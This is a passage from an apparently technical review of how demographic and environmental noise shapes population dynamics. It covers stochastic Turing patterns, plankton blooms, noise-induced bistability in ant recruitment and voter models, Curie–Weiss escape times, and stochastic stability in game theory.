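Noise can also change which pattern appears when mean-field theory does predict one. Yanagisawa and Sasa (2025), in *Discreteness-induced spatial chaos versus fluctuation-induced spatial order in stochastic Turing pattern formation*, studied a row of Brusselators whose uniform state is unstable even without noise. The mean-field equations settled into irregular patterns that depended on the starting point. Simulations with noise instead approached a regular pattern, and their scaling analysis indicates that it stays regular as the noise becomes arbitrarily weak, provided the system first has unlimited time to settle. This happened only when the pattern was about as fine as the spacing between the Brusselators.

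Butler and Goldenfeld's result therefore overturns the prediction that the sea will look uniform, but not the stability of the uniform state.

### Telling noise-driven patterns from ordinary ones

Plankton patches in the sea could be ordinary Turing patterns, quasi-patterns or the effects of some outside disturbance. Butler and Goldenfeld proposed telling these apart by how quickly the power spectrum falls off at short wavelengths (large k).

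Diffusion makes these short ripples decay at a rate Dk². The power of their slow fluctuations is the strength of the noise divided by (Dk²)². External noise that is equally strong at all wavelengths therefore produces a tail proportional to k⁻⁴. Demographic noise also includes the random movement of individuals, whose contribution grows as k² and makes the tail proportional to k⁻². For an ordinary Turing pattern, Butler and Goldenfeld expect the regular pattern to dominate the spectrum and the power to fall much faster.

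This test assumes that the data are averaged over a long time. In a snapshot, the power of a short-wavelength ripple is the noise strength divided by 2Dk², so outside noise gives a k⁻² tail and demographic noise from movement gives a flat one. Anyone applying the test to an image has to know how long the image was averaged over.

Population density can also help distinguish noise-driven patterns from ordinary Turing patterns. Only the noise-driven patterns should weaken relative to the average population as the number of organisms in a well-mixed patch increases.

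### Tests in bacteria

In the most direct laboratory test, *Stochastic Turing patterns in a synthetic bacterial population* (2018), Karig, Martini and colleagues, including Goldenfeld, gave *E. coli* genes for producing two signalling molecules. One molecule activates production of both, and the other inhibits it. The inhibitor diffused 21.6 times as fast as the activator. According to Illinois Physics' *Researchers engineer bacteria to exhibit stochastic Turing patterns*, the project began as an attempt to produce an ordinary Turing instability, around the time Butler and Goldenfeld were developing their theory.

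The researchers spread the bacteria evenly on a dish. After about 16 hours, red fluorescent spots between 10 and 1,000 times the size of a cell began to appear on a green background. A mixture of red and green cells didn't produce this pattern, and neither did cells that each switched to red or green independently. These results make it unlikely that the spots were simply growing colonies.

In simulations of the genetic circuit, the model without noise produced patterns at a diffusion ratio of 100 but not at the measured 21.6. With noise, it produced irregular spots at 21.6, similar to those in the dish.

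The spectra are harder to interpret. The green tail had an exponent of −2.3 ± 0.4, close to the −2 that Karig and colleagues expected from molecular noise. The red tail had an exponent of −3.9 ± 0.4, close to the −4 they expected from a deterministic system driven by outside noise. They explain the red value with their detailed model, in which the activator's tail has an exponent of −4 over a wide intermediate range and reaches −2 only at still shorter wavelengths. This is plausible, but only one of the two colours had the exponent expected from molecular noise in the simple test. Fluorescence images may also fall between a snapshot and a long average, so the green tail alone does not rule out outside noise.

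The bacteria also may not have needed noise to form a pattern. The team's noise-free model put the circuit either outside the range for ordinary Turing patterns or just inside it, depending on the medium in which they measured diffusion. They also drew 500 random sets of parameters, varying each parameter by up to 50 percent. Ordinary Turing patterns appeared in 18.8 percent of the sets and noise-driven patterns in another 13.2 percent. Noise thus enlarged the pattern-forming range by 70 percent, which is substantial but much smaller than the drop from 27.8 to 2.48 suggests.

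A second case comes from a natural organism, *Anabaena*, a bacterium that grows in chains of cells. When it runs short of nitrogen, single cells at nearly regular intervals turn into nitrogen-fixers. Di Patti, Lavacchi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust stochastic Turing patterns in the development of a one-dimensional cyanobacterial organism*, tracked growing filaments and found evidence that the relevant molecules are few enough for chance to matter. Their noise-free model forms Turing patterns only in a limited range of parameters, and that range shrinks markedly as the diffusion rates of its two inhibitors become equal.

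In both cases the noise comes from small numbers of molecules inside cells, not from births and deaths of organisms. The experiments therefore support the general mechanism but do not test it in plankton.

### How well the model fits real plankton

Field data on plankton are too limited to decide the matter. Butler and Goldenfeld note that turbulent stirring causes most patchiness at scales above tens of metres, and that few measurements exist at the scale of metres, where the Turing mechanism might operate. Real plankton also include many interacting species, and several of the model's parameters do not clearly correspond to anything biologists measure.

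Levin himself later criticised the original model. In *Patchiness and Demographic Noise in Three Ecological Examples* (2012), Bonachela, Muñoz and Levin point out that zooplankton (drifting animals, here the herbivores) can actively gather together rather than just diffuse. The model also predicts that algae will be patchier than zooplankton, but observations don't support this. The weak herbivore peak at r = 10 suggests that adding demographic noise doesn't remove this problem.

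Bonachela and colleagues also simulated a simplified version with demographic noise and found patches almost everywhere in the range where plankton survive. They then made both species diffuse equally fast and removed the algae's self-promotion, which rules out Turing patterns. For any positive growth rate of the algae, the mean-field equations still have a stable state in which both species survive, and extinction is an unstable fixed point. In the simulations, both species died out when the growth rate was below about 0.317, even on a grid of four million sites. Noise therefore reversed which of the two states lasts. This reversal occurs at low densities, where the noise is strong compared with the population.

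### How noise can set off blooms

Olla used a model that James Truscott and John Brindley published in 1994. For algae of density a and zooplankton of density z, it reads

da/dt = ga(1 − a/K) − Ra²z/(a² + c²)

dz/dt = γRa²z/(a² + c²) − δz

Algae grow at a rate g of 0.3 per day until they approach the limit K, which is 108 milligrams of carbon per cubic metre. Zooplankton graze at a rate of up to R, but less efficiently when algae are scarcer than c, which is 5.7 milligrams of carbon per cubic metre. They convert a fraction γ of what they eat into growth, and die at a rate δ of only 0.012 per day.

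With constant temperature, the only stable state has about 4 milligrams of algae per cubic metre, but the system can take a long route back to it. If zooplankton become too scarce to control the algae, a bloom follows, in which the algae multiply towards K before the slower-growing zooplankton catch up and bring them down again.

Olla added seasons by letting the temperature swing 6°C above and below its yearly average and letting algal growth double with every 10°C of warming, so the growth rate varied between about 0.2 and 0.45 per day. Instead of a single resting state, the mean-field equations then have two stable yearly cycles, a small one without blooms and a large one with them. If the swing is much smaller, only the no-bloom cycle exists. If the swing exceeds about 6.1°C, the no-bloom cycle becomes unstable even without noise.

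The noise comes from the zooplankton, because there is only about one animal per litre, whereas algae are numerous enough to treat as continuous. Olla measures the strength of the noise by dividing the mass of one animal by the typical plankton mass in a column of water about as wide as the distance an animal drifts in its lifetime. In the simulations at 6°C, the sea switched to the bloom cycle when this ratio exceeded about 4 × 10⁻⁵, meaning that the typical plankton mass in a column was less than that of about 25,000 animals.

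At that threshold, densities typically fluctuate by only about 0.6 percent. Noise this weak is enough because a swing of 6°C is within 2 percent of 6.1°C, where mean-field theory itself loses the no-bloom cycle. For swings further below 6.1°C, only stronger noise can cause the switch. Olla's result is mainly that noise slightly lowers a temperature threshold that mean-field theory already predicts.

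The threshold also depends on how long one waits. Olla counted the no-bloom cycle as lost if the average density of algae exceeded ten times c within ten years. Weaker noise could presumably cause the same switch over a longer period, since the no-bloom cycle is metastable.

### Why a larger sea does not prevent the switch

In a single well-mixed sea, a larger population would make the noise weaker and the switch much rarer. In a sea with many patches, the switch can start in one patch, so the whole population doesn't have to fluctuate together. Noise pushes a patch into the bloom cycle most easily at the times of year when the two cycles are close together. If the patch is wide enough, it survives losing algae to its surroundings. The algae it loses then push neighbouring patches into the bloom cycle, and the bloom spreads even without more noise.

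Olla tested the spreading step by switching the noise off. The simulated sea started as a random mixture of the two cycles, with 23.5 percent of points in the bloom cycle. Bloom regions that were large enough survived and expanded until they took over. With two connected compartments, one blooming and one not, the blooming compartment always made the other bloom too.

This is why the effect may persist in an infinitely large sea. Each patch has the same small chance of tipping however many others there are, and one that tips is enough to start the spread. A larger sea should switch sooner because it has more places where a bloom can begin. Olla supports this with the argument above and simulations of a finite area, but does not prove it for the infinite case. With noise, the no-bloom cycle is no longer permanent, though it remains stable against small disturbances.

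Whether the noise in real water is strong enough depends on depth and mixing. In water 5 metres deep, the threshold corresponds to a diffusivity of about 0.2 square metres per day, roughly twice what microscopic swimming alone would produce. The noise is inversely proportional to both depth and diffusivity, so water that mixes ten times as strongly would have a tenth of the noise and fall well below the threshold at 6°C. Olla also leaves out large-scale currents. The mechanism is therefore most plausible in shallow, calm water, and even there the weather could have the same result. Earlier work on this model found an effect of similar size from random temperature changes of about 1°C lasting around a month.

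## Can noise create states that mean-field equations do not contain?

Random weather and random births can each trigger a bloom in Olla's plankton model. In a larger, well-mixed sea, the randomness in births averages out, but the weather does not, because it affects every organism at once. Both kinds of randomness can also give a population preferred states that its mean-field equation lacks. A fluctuating environment can do this at any population size, but chance events among individuals can do it only below a critical size.

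### States created by a fluctuating environment

Werner Horsthemke and René Lefever developed the theory of the environmental kind in the 1970s, and the states it describes became known as noise-induced transitions. Arnold, Horsthemke and Lefever (1978), in *White and Coloured External Noise and Transition Phenomena in Nonlinear Systems*, analysed a population of two types, in which the share x of one type obeys

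dx/dt = ½ − x + λx(1 − x)

The term ½ − x represents individuals changing type at random, which pulls the population towards an even split. The environment sets λ, which favours one type when positive and the other when negative. For any constant λ there is exactly one fixed point, and it is stable. At λ = 0 this point is the even split.

Now let λ fluctuate around zero as white noise of strength σ². If σ² is below 2, the population is most often found near the even split. Above 2, the even split becomes the least likely state in its neighbourhood, and two peaks appear at

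x = ½[1 ± √(1 − 2/σ²)]

At σ² = 8 they lie at about 7 and 93 percent. The environment favours neither type on average, yet one type usually dominates.

The reason is easiest to see when λ changes slowly enough that x stays close to the fixed point for the current λ. That point is near 1 when λ is strongly positive and near 0 when λ is strongly negative, and making λ more extreme barely moves it. If λ varies widely, x therefore spends most of its time near 0 or 1. In this slow limit, the peak in the distribution of x splits in two once the variance of λ exceeds 2/3, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on treating the noise as white.

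Arnold and colleagues took σ² to be independent of system size, whereas the variance from internal fluctuations falls in proportion to 1/N. Adding individuals therefore does not remove these states. Fluctuating news that reaches all agents alike could split a population of any size in this way, but that would not be an effect of finite numbers.

### The Itô–Stratonovich dispute

The threshold of σ² = 2 depends on a mathematical convention. The fluctuating term is white noise multiplied by x(1 − x), and x changes while the noise acts, so the calculation needs a rule for which value of x to use. Itô's rule uses the value at the start of each small time step, while Stratonovich's uses a value midway through it. White noise is so rough that the two rules give different results even in the limit of small steps, whereas for smooth functions they would agree.

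With g(x) = x(1 − x), Stratonovich's rule amounts to adding an average push of ½σ²g(x)g′(x) to Itô's equation. Here the push points towards the even split, so it takes more noise to produce two peaks, and the threshold rises from σ² = 2 to σ² = 4. At σ² = 3, the same written equation gives two peaks under Itô's rule and one under Stratonovich's.

Van Kampen objected that an equation of this kind is only a "pre-equation", with no meaning until someone supplies the rule for interpreting it. In *Ito versus Stratonovich revisited*, Smythe, Moss and colleagues (1983) added the experiment they thought the debate lacked. They simulated the equation above on a digital computer, using the value of x at the start of each step, and found the split near Itô's threshold. They also built an electronic circuit that obeys the same equation and fed it noise from a generator. The circuit's voltage split near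 Stratonovich's threshold, and the result stayed the same when they varied the noise bandwidth between 60 and 1,500 hertz.

Stratonovich's rule is the right limit for smooth noise that fluctuates much faster than the system responds, and real external noise is smooth on short enough timescales. But Smythe and colleagues were too general in concluding that the rule describes what happens in nature. Their digital simulation was also a real process, and it drew a fresh random number at each step, as Itô's rule assumes. Mannella and McClintock write in *Itô versus Stratonovich* (2012) that physicists had settled the matter to general satisfaction some thirty years earlier, and that new experimental techniques had reopened it. They dispute some of the newer findings.

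For demographic noise, van Kampen avoided choosing a convention for the noise by starting from the master equation. The rules give the rate of every event in every state, and an individual acts at the rate set by the state just before it acts. Expanding the master equation therefore determines both the average pull and the noise. One can write the result in either convention, as long as the pull is adjusted to match.

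The ant colony introduced earlier shows what can go wrong otherwise. When ants change source on their own at a rate of 1/1,000, the colony's critical size is 1,000 ants. Applying Stratonovich's rule to the correct noise strength and the mean-field pull would give 500.

### From a chemical loop to a colony of ants

Demographic noise can create states even when the environment doesn't change. *Transitions induced by the discreteness of molecules in a small autocatalytic system* (Togashi and Kaneko, 2001) simulated four chemicals that react in a loop in a small container. When a molecule of chemical 1 meets a molecule of chemical 2, it turns into chemical 2. In the same way, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 1. Molecules of all four also drift slowly in and out of the container. The mean-field equations have a single stable state, with equal concentrations.

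Large containers behaved that way. In small ones, chemicals 1 and 3 were plentiful for long periods while 2 and 4 were almost absent, or the other way round. With the exchange rate D at 1/64, this pattern appeared at volumes of 32 (about 130 molecules) and below, and had disappeared by a volume of 128.

Chemicals 1 and 3 cannot react with each other, so once 2 and 4 have run out, nothing happens until a new molecule drifts in. If it is a molecule of 2, it multiplies by converting 1, but 3 converts 2 in turn, and soon 2 is gone again. The pattern breaks only when 1 or 3 is nearly exhausted and molecules of both 2 and 4 arrive at about the same time.

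How small the system must be depends on D. Togashi and Kaneko found that the pattern appears only when D multiplied by the volume is below roughly 1, so that few molecules arrive in the time a reaction takes. At D = 10⁻⁶, they saw it with 40,000 molecules.

Biancalani and colleagues argued that the same mechanism explains a classic experiment in which ants crowded onto one of two identical food sources and later moved to the other. The economist Alan Kirman had already noticed that queues and stock markets behave similarly and had proposed a simple model of recruitment. Researchers have reinvented the model several times. Population geneticists call it the Moran model with mutation, and physicists call it the noisy voter model.

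### Deriving the two preferred states

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of N ants at the two sources, and let z = x₁ − x₂, which plays the same role here as m does for opinions. We measure time so that recruitment happens at rate 1, and let ε be the rate at which an ant changes source by itself. Ants then move to source 1 at a total rate of N(x₁x₂ + εx₂) and to source 2 at a total rate of N(x₁x₂ + εx₁). The recruitment term x₁x₂ is the same in both rates.

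Each move changes z by 2/N. Multiplying the difference between the two rates by 2/N gives the average motion, from which recruitment cancels:

dz/dt = −2εz

Nothing cancels in the noise, because a move in either direction counts as a disturbance. Multiplying the sum of the rates by (2/N)² gives a variance, per unit of time, of

(2/N)(1 + 2ε − z²)

The linear noise approximation would fix this at its even-split value, where it is largest, and so miss what follows. Keeping the full expression gives the nonlinear Fokker–Planck equation:

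∂P/∂t = ∂(2εzP)/∂z + (1/N)·∂²[(1 + 2ε − z²)P]/∂z²

In the long run P stops changing, and since no ants enter or leave, there is no net flow of probability in either direction. Then

d/dz[(1 + 2ε − z²)P] = −2εNzP

and the solution is

P(z) ∝ (1 + 2ε − z²)^(N/N_c − 1), with N_c = 1/ε

The sign of the exponent determines where P is highest. In a colony larger than N_c, the exponent is positive and P is highest at the even split. In a smaller colony, it is negative, so P is highest where the bracket is smallest, at the two ends. At N = N_c, the exponent is zero and every split is equally likely.

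Take ε = 0.001, so that N_c = 1,000, and ask how often more than 95 percent of the ants are at one source, which means |z| above 0.9. Leaving out the small 2ε term, the integrals are elementary:

- At N = 500, P is proportional to 1/√(1 − z²), and the fraction of time is 1 − (2/π)·arcsin(0.9), or about 29 percent.
- At N = 1,000, P is flat, and the fraction is 10 percent.
- At N = 1,500, P is proportional to √(1 − z²), a semicircle, and the fraction is about 4 percent.

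The distribution's peak moves from the middle to the extremes at N_c, but behaviour changes gradually with colony size. A colony of 1,500 ants still crowds onto one source now and then, and one of 500 still spends much of its time between the extremes. The extremes dominate only well below the critical size, with a colony of 100 ants spending about 75 percent of its time near them.

### Why the peaks move away from the fixed point

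The peaks of P need not coincide with the fixed points of the mean-field equation when the noise varies from state to state. Mendler, Falk and Drossel (2018), in *Analysis of stochastic bifurcations with phase portraits*, give a way of finding the peaks without solving for P. One subtracts from the average motion a term for the slope of the noise strength, and looks for the fixed points of what is left. For the ants this gives

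−2εz + 2z/N = 2z(1/N − ε)

The first term points towards the even split and the second points away from it. The second is larger whenever N is below 1/ε. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, the second term would vanish and the even split would be the only peak, whatever the population size.

*Exact results for a noise-induced bistable system* (Houchmandzadeh and Vallade, 2015) shows that the average number of ants at a source obeys the mean-field equation exactly for every population size N, so the outward term doesn't change the average.

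The method needs more care with several variables. Mendler and colleagues point out that a system moving around a cycle spends more time where it moves slowly. P therefore has peaks at places the system only passes through.

### Noise, discreteness or small numbers?

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade solved the master equation exactly, and their distribution also becomes flat at N_c. The two peaks are therefore not a product of the approximation, even though it treats the number of ants as continuous and N_c marks the point where its formula for P becomes infinite (or nearly so) at the ends. For the 500 ants above, the exact distribution gives 29 percent, the same as the simplified formula. Keeping the 2ε term would have made the approximation slightly worse, at 27 percent.

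The exact solution also gives the probability that all the ants are at the same source, which a continuous density cannot give. With ε = 0.001, that probability is about 61 percent for 100 ants and 5 percent for 500.

A still shorter argument comes from Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*. Let n be the number of ants at source 1. In the long run, the colony moves from n − 1 to n as often as it moves back. It therefore spends more time at n than at n − 1 if the rate of moving up from n − 1 exceeds the rate of moving down from n. With the rates above, the difference between the two is

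(ε − 1/N)(N + 1 − 2n)

Below the even split, the second bracket is positive. The time spent in each state thus rises towards the middle if ε is greater than 1/N and falls if it is less. Mean-field theory compares the rates up and down at the same n, where recruitment cancels. The comparison between neighbouring states is off by one ant, and that one ant supplies the missing 1/N. (Calvert and colleagues find a critical size larger by one, because in their version an ant cannot meet itself.)

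Researchers disagree about what to call the cause of these states. Togashi and Kaneko attributed theirs to discreteness, since a chemical can fall to exactly zero molecules, and reported that a standard equation with added noise did not reproduce them. Biancalani and colleagues attribute the ants' states to noise whose strength depends on the state. Calvert and colleagues say the cause is "fewness" rather than discreteness or noise, because the critical size can be found from an ordinary deterministic equation.

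The continuous equation produces both peaks once the noise has the right form, so the ant model doesn't need strict discreteness. A small population seems to explain when the effect occurs, but not how. Calvert and colleagues derive their deterministic equation from the long-run distribution of a random process, and a colony with no randomness would settle at the even split whatever its size.

Their paper is more useful as a warning about evidence, because many groups change their behaviour at some size for reasons that have little to do with noise. In one experiment they describe, colonies of 700 or more pharaoh ants foraged along scent trails and colonies of 600 or fewer did not. Ordinary mean-field analysis explains this, because a trail needs enough ants to renew it. Similarly, cockroaches offered two identical shelters gather in one only when there are enough of them. In both cases the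 coordinated behaviour appears as the group grows, whereas noise-induced agreement disappears. Schools of fish are a better candidate for noise-induced agreement, because small schools swim in a common direction and larger ones do not, even though local density and interactions between neighbours stay much the same.

### How long the colony stays at one source

A colony below the critical size eventually moves from one source to the other. In a colony far below that size, with all N ants at source 2, lone defectors appear at rate Nε, because each ant leaves by itself at rate ε. A defector can recruit others or be recruited back, and recruitment favours neither side. Each of the N ants is therefore equally likely to be the one whose choice spreads to the whole colony, so the defector's choice spreads with probability 1/N. The colony switches at rate Nε × 1/N = ε, which does not depend on its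 size.

Takeovers also last longer in larger colonies, and this adds a term that does depend on N. Biancalani and colleagues calculated the average time T from one extreme to the other. For small colonies, in the time units used above, their result is

T = (π/ε) · N/(N_c − 2N) · cot(πN/N_c)

When N is much smaller than N_c, this becomes a straight line. Suppose that recruitment happens at a rate r in ordinary time, such as per minute, and lone changes at a rate s, so that N_c = r/s. Then

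T ≈ 1/s + 2N/r

This growth is far slower than the exponential growth of ordinary escape times, so measuring T at several population sizes can help distinguish the two.

The line also gives an estimate of N_c. An observer measures T for several small colonies and plots it against N. The intercept is 1/s and the slope is 2/r, so

N_c = 2 × intercept / slope

If r is 1 per minute and s is 1/1,000 per minute, colonies of 50 and 100 ants take about 1,100 and 1,200 minutes. The slope is 2 minutes per ant and the intercept is 1,000 minutes, which gives N_c = 1,000. The observer can therefore find N_c without seeing a colony near that size or measuring either rate directly.

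In practice this requires long observation, because the standard deviation of the times between switches is about equal to their mean. Showing that colonies of 50 and 100 ants differ would take roughly a thousand switches at each size. Comparing colonies of 50 and 200 would take a little over a hundred at each size, and the straight line is still accurate to within about 3 percent there. Software agents would be much easier to observe for this long than ants.

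Biancalani and colleagues needed a second, longer formula for colonies near the critical size. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade object that the derivation gives no point at which to change from one formula to the other. Their own exact sum applies to colonies of every size, and for small colonies it confirms the linear relationship, with N − 1 in place of N.

### A gradual collapse that becomes abrupt

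Noise can also change how a population responds to worsening conditions. Majumder, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*, modelled vegetation on a grid of N sites. A plant can seed a neighbouring empty site with probability p and dies with probability d. Plants can also help their neighbours, and strong help makes a collapse abrupt even in mean-field theory. Without any help, the share ρ of sites with plants obeys

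dρ/dt = (p − d)ρ − pρ²

As conditions worsen and p falls, plant cover shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at p = d.

In a finite landscape, the distribution of ρ can have two peaks, one at zero and one at a positive value. The positive peak then disappears before its cover reaches zero, and at a higher p than mean-field theory predicts. The cause is similar to that in the ant example, since births and deaths become rare as cover approaches zero and the noise therefore vanishes there. In simulations with d = 0.3, the distribution had two peaks on a grid of 16 × 16 sites for p between about 0.45 and 0.5, but showed no sign of them on grids of 128 × 128.

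The jump is small in the equation that leaves out spatial structure. If we apply the peak-finding method to this equation with d = 0.3, the vegetated state disappears at a cover of about 10 percent in a landscape of 100 sites and 1 percent in one of 10,000.

The simulations also probably exaggerate the contrast between small and large grids. Majumder and colleagues plotted the bare state as an alternative if at least one run ended there, and they made 10,000 runs on the smallest grid but only 100 on the large ones. A bare landscape is an absorbing state because nothing reseeds it, so every finite landscape in this model eventually ends up bare, though it may stay vegetated for a very long time first. The ants differ because those that switch source on their own always bring the colony back from the extremes.

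In other ecological models, demographic noise smooths abrupt collapses instead. Majumder and colleagues conjecture that the smoothing comes from interactions between neighbouring sites, which those models include along with the noise.

### Reducing copying to random switching

If copying is fast enough, there is little need to track every act of recruitment. *Noise-induced manifolds*, by Worsfold, Ryan and Morris, gives a general method for leaving out these individual events. The first step is to find the states in which the copying noise vanishes, such as all the ants at one source. The next is to calculate the rate at which slower processes push the population off such a state, and multiply it by the probability that copying then carries the population to another. In the resulting model, the population jumps at random between a few states, at rates calculated from the original rules. The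 argument about lone defectors above is the simplest case of this method.

The method is more useful when other conditions change while the population stays in one state. In the paper's model, one food source runs down as the ants exploit it and recovers once they leave, and lone ants abandon a source more quickly as it becomes the worse of the two. The colony then usually arrives at a source when it has little reason to leave, and becomes steadily more likely to leave the longer it stays, so very short and very long stays both become rarer. The standard deviation of the length of a stay equals the average when the sources are constant, but was about 69 percent of the average with depletion.

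While the colony feeds elsewhere, a lone ant sometimes returns to the depleted source and recruits a few others before they all go back. Even these failed takeovers keep the source from recovering fully.

The basic method treats switches as instantaneous, so it works only when copying is very fast. In a two-chemical version of Togashi and Kaneko's system, the error stayed below a chosen limit only when copying was more than about 170 times as fast as the slow processes. Correcting for the time that switches take lowered that threshold to about 13 times. Both examples in the paper have only two states to switch between. The researchers expect the approach to extend to voters with many opinions, but they have not worked that out. They have tested the correction against exact solutions but have not proved that it converges.

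### When to expect such states

Noise can create such states only if copying is more common than independent changes of opinion by a factor larger than the population size. Suppose that an agent revising its opinion copies a random other agent with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the coin tosses leave its opinion unchanged, so independent changes happen at a rate of (1 − c)/2 and the critical population size is 2c/(1 − c). This is only 18 agents if they toss a coin one time in ten, about 200 if they do so one time in a hundred, and about 2,000 if they do so one time in a thousand.

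The critical size also depends on who copies whom. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models from statistical physics, notes that it shifts in networks where some individuals have many more connections than others.

The noise must also be weakest at the extremes, so an agent in a unanimous group must almost never choose the other option. The language-model agents of De Marzo and colleagues do not meet this condition when their majority force β is below 1, because they would choose the other option at least 12 percent of the time even in a unanimous group. They can meet it when β is well above 1, but the two majority states are then already stable in the mean-field equation.

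Finally, copying must not favour any option. If one option spread slightly more easily, the mean-field equation would contain a steady pull towards it, and in a large enough population that pull would outweigh the noise.

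## How long does a finite population stay in a stable state?

The ants' switching time grows only in a straight line with colony size, because recruitment pulls them in neither direction. Agents that follow the majority with β above 1 are different. The mean-field equation pulls them back towards the majority state, and their escape time grows exponentially:

T ≈ C·exp(N × barrier)

The barrier is a per-agent quantity that depends on the rule the agents follow but not on how many there are. C changes little with N by comparison.

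The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed the general theory. To leave a stable state, a population has to move against the average pull toward it. The probability that a population of N agents follows a particular path is roughly exp(−N × action), where the action measures how far the path departs from mean-field motion and for how long. In a large population, the path with the smallest action is so much more likely than the rest that it alone determines the escape time, and its action is the barrier.

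### The barrier for majority-following agents

Take agents that choose A with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm)]. As with the ants, the long-run times that the population spends in two neighbouring states are in the ratio of the switching rates between them, which for large N gives

P(n)/P(n−1) ≈ W₊/W₋ = e^(2βm)·(1 − m)/(1 + m)

The logarithm of this ratio is 2[βm − artanh(m)], where artanh is the inverse of tanh. It is positive all the way from the even split to the stable majority m*. Adding up the logarithms over every step, each of which changes m by 2/N, gives N times

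barrier = ∫₀^(m*) [βm − artanh(m)] dm = −½[βm*² + ln(1 − m*²)]

The population has to pass through the even split to change sides, and it is exp(N × barrier) times less likely to be there than at m*, up to a modest factor.

At β = 1.2 the stable margins are m ≈ ±0.66, where about 83 percent of the agents agree, and the barrier is 0.024.

| β | Barrier per agent | Exponential factor, 100 agents | Exponential factor, 1,000 agents | Extra agents that make the wait ten times longer |
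|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0067 | 2 | 800 | 344 |
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 11 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 96 |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 100,000 | 10⁵⁰ | 20 |

Multiplying these factors by C gives the times. At β = 1.2, C is about 30 revisions per agent, so a population of 100 keeps its majority for a few hundred revisions per agent, and a population of 1,000 for about a trillion revisions per agent.

The barrier is low because a move away from the majority is almost as likely as a move towards it. At β = 1.2, moves towards the majority never outnumber moves away from it by more than 12 percent. But a population of 100 agents needs 33 net moves away from the majority to reach an even split, and a population of 1,000 needs about 330.

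The linear noise approximation gives an exponent of 0.123 per agent, about five times too large, because it doesn't account for how the pull weakens near the even split. For 1,000 agents, it gives a factor of 10⁵³ instead of 3 × 10¹⁰.

Physicists call this model the Curie–Weiss magnet. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved that this exponential factor appears in the time it takes for the influence of the starting state to fade. They also showed that the barrier is close to ¾(β − 1)² when β is just above 1, so it has little effect unless (β − 1)²N is large. For 10,000 agents at β = 1.01, (β − 1)²N is only 1. The mean-field equation has two stable majorities at this β, but the population moves between them within roughly √N = 100 revisions per agent.

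When the barrier does matter, settling is much faster than escape. According to *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007), a population confined to one side of the even split settles after a number of revisions per agent that grows only as log N. Its chance of escape then no longer depends on how long it has been there, so a convention that has lasted for years is no closer to collapse than a new one. *Long-time propagation of chaos and exit times for metastable mean-field particle systems* (2025) proves for a related class of systems that escape times are approximately exponentially distributed. Under that distribution, about one population in ten switches within the first tenth of the average wait.

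With more than two options, the population jumps between states in which different options dominate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model*, derived precise times for this case when agents follow the majority strongly enough. *Large deviations of mean-field interacting particle systems in a fast varying environment* (2020) describes how Freidlin and Wentzell's method gives escape times whenever each agent has a finite number of possible states, which would include language-model agents with short memories. If an agent's state varies continuously, the population's state is a full distribution rather than a list of the share of agents in each state. *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds for Mean-Field Interacting Diffusions on the Circle* (2026) extends the theory to one such case.

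Population biologists usually calculate the barrier by another method, reviewed in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016). They assume that the probability of a state has the form exp(−N·S), put this into the master equation and solve for S. *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (2009) found that when an unstable fixed point separates the population from extinction, the average wait is, to a good approximation, the same as if another stable state lay on the far side, because the wait depends on the rate at which probability leaks over the barrier.

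### Estimating rare switches by simulation

For two-option agents, a computer can calculate the average wait for a switch directly from the master equation, but agents with memories have far too many population states for that. The simplest alternative is to measure the average wait at a few small population sizes and plot its logarithm against N, where the slope is the barrier. At β = 1.2, populations of 100 and 200 both switch often enough to measure, and their average waits differ by a factor of about 11.

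Extrapolating that line to 1,000 agents is risky because a 5 percent error in the slope changes the predicted wait by a factor of more than three. The extrapolation also relies on agents following the same rule in groups of every size.

Splitting methods estimate the chance of a crossing between the two states without the extrapolation. A researcher sets several thresholds between the states and runs many copies of the population from the first threshold. Some copies reach the second before falling back, and the researcher starts new copies from the states in which those arrived. This repeats at each threshold, and the product of the success rates estimates the chance of a full crossing. If ten stages each succeed 9 percent of the time, that chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small for direct simulation to sample in practice.

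### Why the order of limits matters

Suppose the two-option agents start with a majority for A at β = 1.2. Over any fixed period, the chance of a switch shrinks to zero as N grows, so in the infinite limit the majority is permanent. But for any fixed N, the population eventually switches, and over unlimited time it spends half its time on each side wherever it started. Increasing N in this long-run distribution narrows its two peaks but leaves half the probability in each. The first result describes a real population observed for much less than the escape time, and the second describes one observed for much longer.

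Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, made the fixed-period result precise for populations in which one agent at a time reconsiders its strategy. With two strategies, the probability that the share of either strays from the mean-field solution by ε or more during the period is at most

2·exp(−cε²N)

for large N, where c is a positive constant for the given game and period. Kurtz's theorem already implied that this probability goes to zero. The exponential bound let Benaïm and Weibull show in addition that a population which enters the basin of a stable state stays near that state for a time that itself grows exponentially with N.

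They acknowledge that a population of pure imitators will eventually reach an absorbing state, but they expect this to take so long in a large population that it is "of little practical relevance". Their theorem also requires an individual rule that does not change with N, and most of De Marzo and colleagues' language models do not meet this condition.

A slight bias toward A makes the predictions of the two limits differ more. If agents choose A with probability ½[1 + tanh(1.2m + 0.01)], they choose it 50.5 percent of the time at an even split, and both majorities are still stable in the mean-field equation. But over unlimited time, 1,000 agents spend about 500,000 times as long with a majority for A as with a majority for B, and this ratio grows exponentially with N. The long-run analysis therefore predicts a majority for A from any starting point, while the mean-field equation predicts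 that the initial majority will persist.

### Stochastic stability in economics

Many games have several equilibria, and economists saw that noise might select one. Foster and Young, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), objected that the usual test of evolutionary stability ignores the effect of continual random shocks on long-run behaviour. They proposed a different criterion, stochastic stability, which a state meets if the population still spends a noticeable share of its time there as the noise approaches zero.

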